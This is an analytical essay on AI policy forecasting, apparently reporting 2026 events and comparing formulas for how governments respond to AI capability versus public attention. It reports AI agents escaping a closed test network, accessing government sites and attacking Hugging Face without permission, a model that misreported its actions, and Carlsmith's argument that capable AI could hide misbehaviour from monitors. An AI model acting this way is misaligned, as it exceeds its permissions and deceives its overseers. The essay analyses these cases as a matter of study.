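### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next pause followed an incident that the public did not know about. On 20 September an agent in a supposedly closed test environment got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The company considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, but on 25 September it announced that it had paused training of its latest models and would replace the affected run with a new one that included more work on alignment.

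Public pressure was high by then, because OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause to those cases. But nobody outside the company could have demanded a reaction to the 20 September escape before OpenAI revealed it. OpenAI detected the escape through monitoring it had introduced because of the summer's incidents. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products kept running throughout, so the pause affected only future models.

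Three days later, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions.

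Test results best explain this decision, although incidents had probably determined which results mattered. The agents at Hugging Face had failed to stay within the task. Public pressure is harder to rule out, because the announcement came the day before the White House meeting at which the companies signed the accord. However, the Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

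Beaumont called this a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model. About seven weeks later, in mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

By then OpenAI had isolated its research systems more strictly, extended its monitoring and promised the new training run. This doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra came from that run, or that it passed the two evaluations its predecessor had done badly on. Seven weeks is little time to train a flagship model from scratch, so Astra may well be a corrected GPT-6.1. Public pressure had not obviously eased. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in the same week Artificial Analysis published its ranking. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1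 mainly to calm the public, mid-November was an odd time to release its successor. That is some reason to think the model's behaviour had improved.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It said it had not relied on its observations of current models.

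This goes further than "we can't rule it out". Anthropic was reacting to a forecast of capability, which it couldn't have got from a benchmark score or a public controversy. Outsiders had seen some evidence, though. Five days earlier, METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, and said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

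An admission in a securities filing is more credible than one in a blog post because it carries legal risk if it is wrong. It may also have appealed to investors, who were about to pay for rapid progress.

At the end of the month Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Earlier leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index lend his view some support.

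Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the pledge to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's from a dangerous one, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks.

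### When companies set their own thresholds

One objection to this evidence is that the companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what counts as a pass. They can also change the rules. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, and in February 2026 it rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Because a company can drop such commitments when they become inconvenient, forecasters can learn little from them about what it will do when the stakes are highest.

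Declaring a model dangerous can help a company's business, since calling a model too good at hacking also advertises its abilities. That weakens the Astra rating as evidence of restraint. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch and admitted that its newest model was worse than the previous one at keeping within its instructions, which is unlikely to attract customers.

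In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI treated inconclusive biology results as a reason to add safeguards, which also counts against the idea that thresholds are only for show. They could have avoided the expense by declaring the results inconclusive and carrying on as before, and few outsiders could have contradicted them.

But the delays lasted only weeks. None of these cases shows a threshold stopping a developer for long, and no threshold has yet made a leading developer give up its competitive position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when something has forced it to act.

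Measured capability has so far led AI companies to add safeguards and accept delays of a few weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect it to slow them further unless governments make their competitors slow down too. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a law that would also bind his competitors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise says that pacing will take government intervention alongside collective action by developers.

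## Should a forecast of policy responses depend on public attention or on capability?

If Anthropic and OpenAI will slow down much further only when governments make their competitors do the same, forecasting AI also requires forecasting what governments will do. Most published forecasts describe the technology in detail but cover the political response in a few paragraphs or a single number. They also disagree about what triggers that response.

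### What published forecasts assume

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models how quickly AI could go from being able to automate 20% of the world's mental work to all of it, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. In the model, investors and companies "wake up" when firms could profitably use AI to automate 6% of this work within a year. The labour and equipment that go into chip research then grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit.

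In Davidson's model, the input is capability and the response is more investment. It has no comparable point at which governments take notice and become cautious. Davidson mentioned that impressive demonstrations might attract the investment, but he did not model this in detail. Something similar had already happened by June 2023. Google and Meta had changed their plans because of ChatGPT, although Davidson estimated that month that AI could readily automate less than 1% of mental work.

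His longer *Takeoff speeds report* separates the speed at which AI improves from the speed at which it changes the world, because regulation could slow those changes while AI keeps improving. It also warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has become dangerous, so a government that waits for growth or unemployment figures to move could respond very late.

Caution has a larger role in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith split the risk that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

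1. It becomes feasible to build advanced AI agents that make plans and understand how power works (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that look attractive but would seek power in unintended ways (40%).
4. Some of these agents do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
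6. This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value of humanity's future (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises contain implicit assumptions about how society will respond. He expected a good number of "warning shots", in which fairly weak AI systems misbehave while people can still control them. The fourth premise can be true only if society responds inadequately to these. He thought serious incidents would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to use less nuclear power. In his account, therefore, an incident triggers the response, and a high test score alone would not.

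*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the scenario, officials and the public react to different things. In February 2027, officials learn at a private briefing that OpenBrain's unreleased model is almost as good as the best human hackers and can run in thousands of copies. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The president adds security requirements to a defence contract but does not slow the company down.

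At first, the public worries about jobs. In October, a whistleblower gives The New York Times a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and the government joins a committee that oversees OpenBrain. By then, the company has been withholding dangerous models from public release since January.

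Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, predicted in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI hacking would scare people before AI bioterrorism did. In 2026 this proved true of officials, but sooner than the scenario expected. *Introducing AI 2027* had the US government taking notice in early 2027, whereas the Treasury was already warning bankers about Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had also announced that model's abilities publicly, while OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, told only a few dozen officials. How much governments know about capability depends partly on what companies choose to reveal.

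### Would a warning shot be enough?

Anyone who bases a forecast on incidents has to assume that governments will respond usefully to them. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, doubted this because Covid-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments had still not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares thought governments that had failed to ban this research, in which few people had a stake, were unlikely to manage the harder problem of AI, which enormous commercial interests favour.

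Commenters replied with counterexamples. The United States acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments also dealt with the Y2K computer bug and unsecured Soviet nuclear weapons before either caused a disaster. One commenter suggested that the government response depends on how sudden the harm is, whether decision-makers feel personally at risk, and whether they have influential advisers and a workable option. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

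Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Soares could be right that no government will do enough to make AI safe, even if a frightening incident leads to new laws, as his critics expect. A policy forecast only has to predict the laws, but an estimate of risk also has to account for whether they would work.

Another commenter thought a warning shot might make the leading companies slow down even if policy did not change. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 was a small example.

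A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, lists eight conditions for a warning shot to work. The event must be likely, early enough to matter, vivid, sudden and surprising. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a policy ready.

The post's examples show that the amount of damage is a poor guide to the reaction. A cyberattack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but drew little lasting attention outside the security field. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They did no physical damage, but the company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

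If attacks worsen gradually, people may get used to each level before the next arrives, which the post calls "frog boiling". A successful attack could also persuade governments to buy more AI for defence. The post concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. But it leaves AI systems that escape human control for later work, and the Hugging Face break-in was closer to such an escape than to the cases the post analyses.

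### Three response functions

These assumptions are easier to compare as formulas. In the simplest, the policy response is proportional to the capability gain:

*R* = *a* × *G*

*R* is the size of the policy response, *G* is the capability gain in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *a* is the amount of response each point produces.

The second formula ignores capability and uses reach and novelty:

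*R* = *b* × *U* × *q*ⁿ

*U* is reach, measured as millions of people who use the system in its first two months. *n* is the number of earlier events of the same kind. *q*, which is between 0 and 1, is the fraction of novelty that remains after each repetition. If *q* is 0.5, the second chatbot is half as novel as the first, and the third is a quarter as novel. *b* converts the result into a policy response.

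The third is a chain with three links:

λ = *k* × *C* × *D*

*A*(*t*) = (1 − δ) × *A*(*t* − 1) + *S*(*t*)

*P*(*t*) = *g* × *A*(*t*)

The first line gives λ, the expected number of striking events per year. It rises with *C*, the capability of the systems in use, and *D*, how widely they are used. *D* must include a company's own tests, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not a product. *k* sets how often capability and deployment together produce an event.

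In the second line, *A*(*t*) is the stock of attention in month *t*. A fraction δ of it fades every month, and new events add their combined size, *S*(*t*). Popular launches and accidents both count as events.

*P*(*t*) is the probability that a government adopts a given kind of measure in month *t*. It depends on attention and on *g*, which reflects who governs and how much they are being asked to do. *g* is higher for a hearing than for a law, and higher for a government that wants AI rules than for one that doesn't. (If *g* × *A*(*t*) comes out above 1, the probability is simply 1.)

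### A worked example of the chain

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose each striking event adds 10 units to the stock of attention, a fifth of which fades every month. For a binding rule, let *g* be 0.01 under a willing government and 0.002 under a reluctant one.

After one event, the willing government has a 10% chance of adopting a rule in the first month, 8% in the second, 6.4% in the third, and so on. These add up to an expected 0.5 rules per event, or *g* × *S* / δ. About half the total comes in the first three months. The expected total for the reluctant government is 0.1 rules from the same event.

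Now let *k* be 0.5, and measure capability and deployment relative to a starting point of 1.

| Situation | *C* | *D* | Striking events per year | Rules per year, willing government | Rules per year, reluctant government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Better systems in wide use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Much better system kept in-house | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

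The most capable system in the table leads to the fewest rules because hardly anyone outside the company encounters it. The first formula predicts that it would get the strongest response, provided the government knew about it, while the second predicts no response because it has no users.

### Five events, three rankings

The same functions can rank ChatGPT, GPT-4, o1, o3 and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The first function uses only the capability gains. The gain for July 2026 is zero because that month's strongest releases, Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1), scored below Claude Fable 5 (162.5) in Epoch AI's index.

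The second function uses a *q* of 0.5 and the lower estimate of ChatGPT's reach, 30 million people in two months. The other three models are assumed to have reached 10 million people each, because most early users had to pay. The break-in had no users.

The third function needs a size for each event. An event gets 5 units for each of three features: anyone could try the system free at launch, the public had met nothing like it, or it harmed an identifiable victim. This rule is meant to keep hindsight out as far as possible. ChatGPT and the break-in have two features each. GPT-4, o1 and o3 have none, so they get only the attention left over from ChatGPT. The break-in also gets 2.6 units left over from Mythos Preview, which had one feature. Attention fades by 20% a month, as before. The willing government's *g* applies until the end of 2024, and the reluctant government's *g* applies afterwards.

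| Event | First function: capability gain | Second function: reach × novelty | Third function: attention | Third function: expected binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 0 | 30 | 10 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 5 | 4.6 | 0.23 |
| o1 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| o3 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| July 2026 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 | 0.13 |

The table below gives the observed reactions. The figures for GPT-4 in the last two columns are a share of ChatGPT's, since both come from the same public attention.

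| Event | Attention | Binding rules it may have influenced |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Very strong | Italy's order, Biden's order, a stricter EU AI Act |
| GPT-4 | Strong, but hard to separate from ChatGPT's | Biden's order, the AI Act's top tier |
| o1 | Weak | California's SB 53, a year later |
| o3 | Weak | SB 53, five months later |
| July 2026 | Very strong in the United States | None yet |

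If response means attention, the first function gets the order almost backwards. It ranks ChatGPT and July 2026 last, although they drew the strongest reactions. Changing *a* can't fix this, because *a* multiplies every gain by the same amount.

The second function does well until 2026. It ranks ChatGPT above GPT-4 unless GPT-4 reached more than 60 million people in its first two months, and above o1 unless o1 reached more than 120 million. But it gives the break-in a score of zero. Counting people who read about an event would fix that, but press coverage is already part of the attention that the function is supposed to predict.

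The third function matches public attention most closely. It ranks both big reactions highest, o1 and o3 lowest, and GPT-4 in between. It also explains why a strong reaction could follow GPT-4 even if GPT-4 did little to cause it.

The ranking changes if only binding rules count as a response. The third function then places ChatGPT's launch above the July 2026 break-in, because the government in power in 2026 was more reluctant to regulate. This ranking fits the record so far, though Congress and the courts have had only a few months to act on the break-in.

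The third function does worse on o1 and o3. It predicts almost no binding rules from either, but evidence about both models helped make the case for SB 53. The California report drew on the technical evidence regardless of public interest. The first function better describes that kind of work, as well as the official testing of new models. A single formula is unlikely to fit a Senate hearing and a state's expert group equally well.

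### Could capability work with a delay?

The first function is easier to defend than the table suggests, because governments may respond to capability about a year late. OpenAI's models improved by 14 points between InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 in early 2022, and the policy surge came in 2023. The frontier rose by 17 points between June 2024 and April 2025, and another strong reaction came in 2026. On this view, ChatGPT and the break-in only happened to be in the news when governments responded to earlier capability gains.

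The timing within each year counts against a fixed delay of a year, which would not make governments act in the same week as an incident. The "kill switch" bill came within weeks of the break-in, and the June restrictions on Anthropic's models came about a day after a phone call.

Forecasts based on public attention and on capability give similar averages over a long period. Even if attention drives policy, more capable and more widely used systems produce more striking events, so policy eventually follows capability. The delay lasts until somebody builds a popular product or something goes wrong. A forecaster may not lose much by using capability alone to estimate roughly how many AI laws there will be in 2036, but predicting whether governments will act before a particular danger arrives requires considering the events that draw public attention.

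Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt even the long-run link. More capable systems can better predict which kinds of misbehaviour people will catch, so they may cause fewer visible incidents even if they are no safer. λ would then fall as *C* rose. Governments that saw fewer incidents might conclude that developers had solved the problem.

### The circularity problem

Salience can explain any reaction after the fact, because a forecaster can call a release salient if it led to forty hearings and not salient if it led to none. Measuring salience by what politicians did is circular, since it uses the response to explain itself. Novelty can have the same problem, because almost any event is the first of some kind. OpenAI could fairly call o1 its first reasoning model, and counting that as novel would give it 5 units of attention in the third function, more than GPT-4 gets. The table gives it none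 because most of the public saw another chatbot, but that judgment is easier to make when we already know the reaction was weak.

Better measures would use data from before the response. For a product, these could be the number of users in the first two months or search volume in the first week. For an incident, they could be the number of victims and the amount of press coverage before any official action. Even search volume stops being independent once a government has acted. Italy's order, for example, must have led some people to search for ChatGPT. A forecaster could measure novelty by asking people before a launch whether they have ever used anything similar.

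Estimates of ChatGPT's early users differ by a factor of three, but ChatGPT comes first with either one. The way o3's audience is counted does change the ranking. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, and if all of them counted as o3's audience, o3 would score 50 in the second function, above ChatGPT's 30. Most of them were not using o3, so the lower figure is more sensible, but a forecaster should choose how to count users before seeing the result.

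Schiff avoided the problem by measuring the public's tweets separately from those of Congress. But public attention can affect what politicians talk about without leading to laws.

### Too many free parameters

The third function fits best partly because it has the most parameters to adjust. The first has only *a*. The second has *b* and *q*, plus a rule for deciding which events are alike. The third has *k*, δ, a way to measure the size of events, and a separate *g* for each level of response by each government, such as Washington, Brussels or Sacramento.

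Five events are too few to estimate that many parameters, and these five are not independent, because GPT-4 followed ChatGPT so closely. The low *g* for 2026 is the weakest part of the example. It reflects Trump's known opposition to AI rules, but it also happens to produce the right answer for July 2026. With a different *g* for every government, the function could fit almost any history.

Researchers could estimate some of the values from other cases, using news coverage of oil spills or data breaches to measure how fast attention fades, and governments' records on other technologies to measure how often they regulate after such events. This would make the ranking a fairer test. Forecasters could also record a prediction from each function before the next big release.

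Cases where the forecasts differ sharply would be the most useful for choosing between them. A large capability gain with no popular product and no incident should draw a strong response if policy depends on capability, and almost none if it depends on public attention or incidents. OpenAI's o1 came close to this in 2024, and the visible response was weak. But governments had less experience with AI then, and some of the bodies that now watch for capability gains were new or did not exist.

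### What the choice does to a risk estimate

Under the first function, governments become a little more cautious with every improvement, so they start early and give the largest gains the most scrutiny. Under the third, they may do little for a year or two and then a great deal in a month, after something has gone wrong. The second is the most worrying for anyone who expects AI to become more dangerous, because if *q* is 0.5, the sixth event of the same kind has about 3% of the novelty of the first, however capable the system behind it.

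Carlsmith's premises can be used to illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose early and steady caution lowers the fourth premise from 65% to 50% and the fifth from 40% to 30%. The overall risk then falls from about 5% to 3%. If caution comes late and by chance, the two premises might instead rise to 80% and 50%, which raises the risk to about 8%. The premises about the technology are the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the assumed response.

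The absolute figures are out of date. Carlsmith gave his first premise a 65% probability in 2021. After the progress of 2026 it looks much more likely, which would raise all three totals.

The response functions differ most when progress stays inside a company. In the worked example, the in-house system caused 0.2 striking events a year. The chance of no event in *T* years is therefore e^(−0.2*T*), which is 82% for one year and 55% for three. In Davidson's model, AI takes a median of three years to go from being able to automate 20% of mental work to being able to automate all of it. In the fastest tenth of his simulations, this takes less than ten months, and the chance of no event in that time would be about 85%. A company that kept its best systems in-house throughout could therefore develop AI able to do all mental work before any striking event drew the public's attention.

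That rate is invented, and a real in-house system might cause more trouble. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, but they drew plenty of attention because they got out. Leaks and resignations can also draw attention, as the memo does in *AI 2027*. A forecaster who believes in the chain should therefore watch whistleblower protection and incident reporting as closely as the models, because both make it more likely that dangerous progress becomes public.

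Caution that comes late could also be stronger. Carlsmith thought that a frightening enough failure might lead to a worldwide ban on some systems, even if such a ban would be politically impossible beforehand. Whether that makes up for the lost time depends on whether people can recover from the first serious failure.

### Rules that respond to measurements

Attention in one year can also raise *a*, the response to each point of capability, in the years that follow. Once a law contains a threshold, a measurement can trigger a duty even if public attention has faded. Under the EU's AI Act, a model above the computing threshold faces the stricter rules by default, without a new scandal or vote. Company safety frameworks work in a similar way.

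A forecast for the next ten years could therefore start with the chain and give more weight to measured capability as such rules accumulate. The shift would not be permanent, since politicians can also remove thresholds, as they did with Biden's reporting rule after just over a year.

Thresholds can also measure the wrong thing. The computing power used to train a model is easy to count, but reasoning models improved partly by using more computing power to work out each answer, which a training threshold leaves out. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model has a larger gap. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's safety institute before deployment, but the agreement defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British government hears nothing while the most dangerous models run in-house. The draft SAFE AI Act would narrow this gap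 by placing government testers inside the companies, where they could see a model before the public does.
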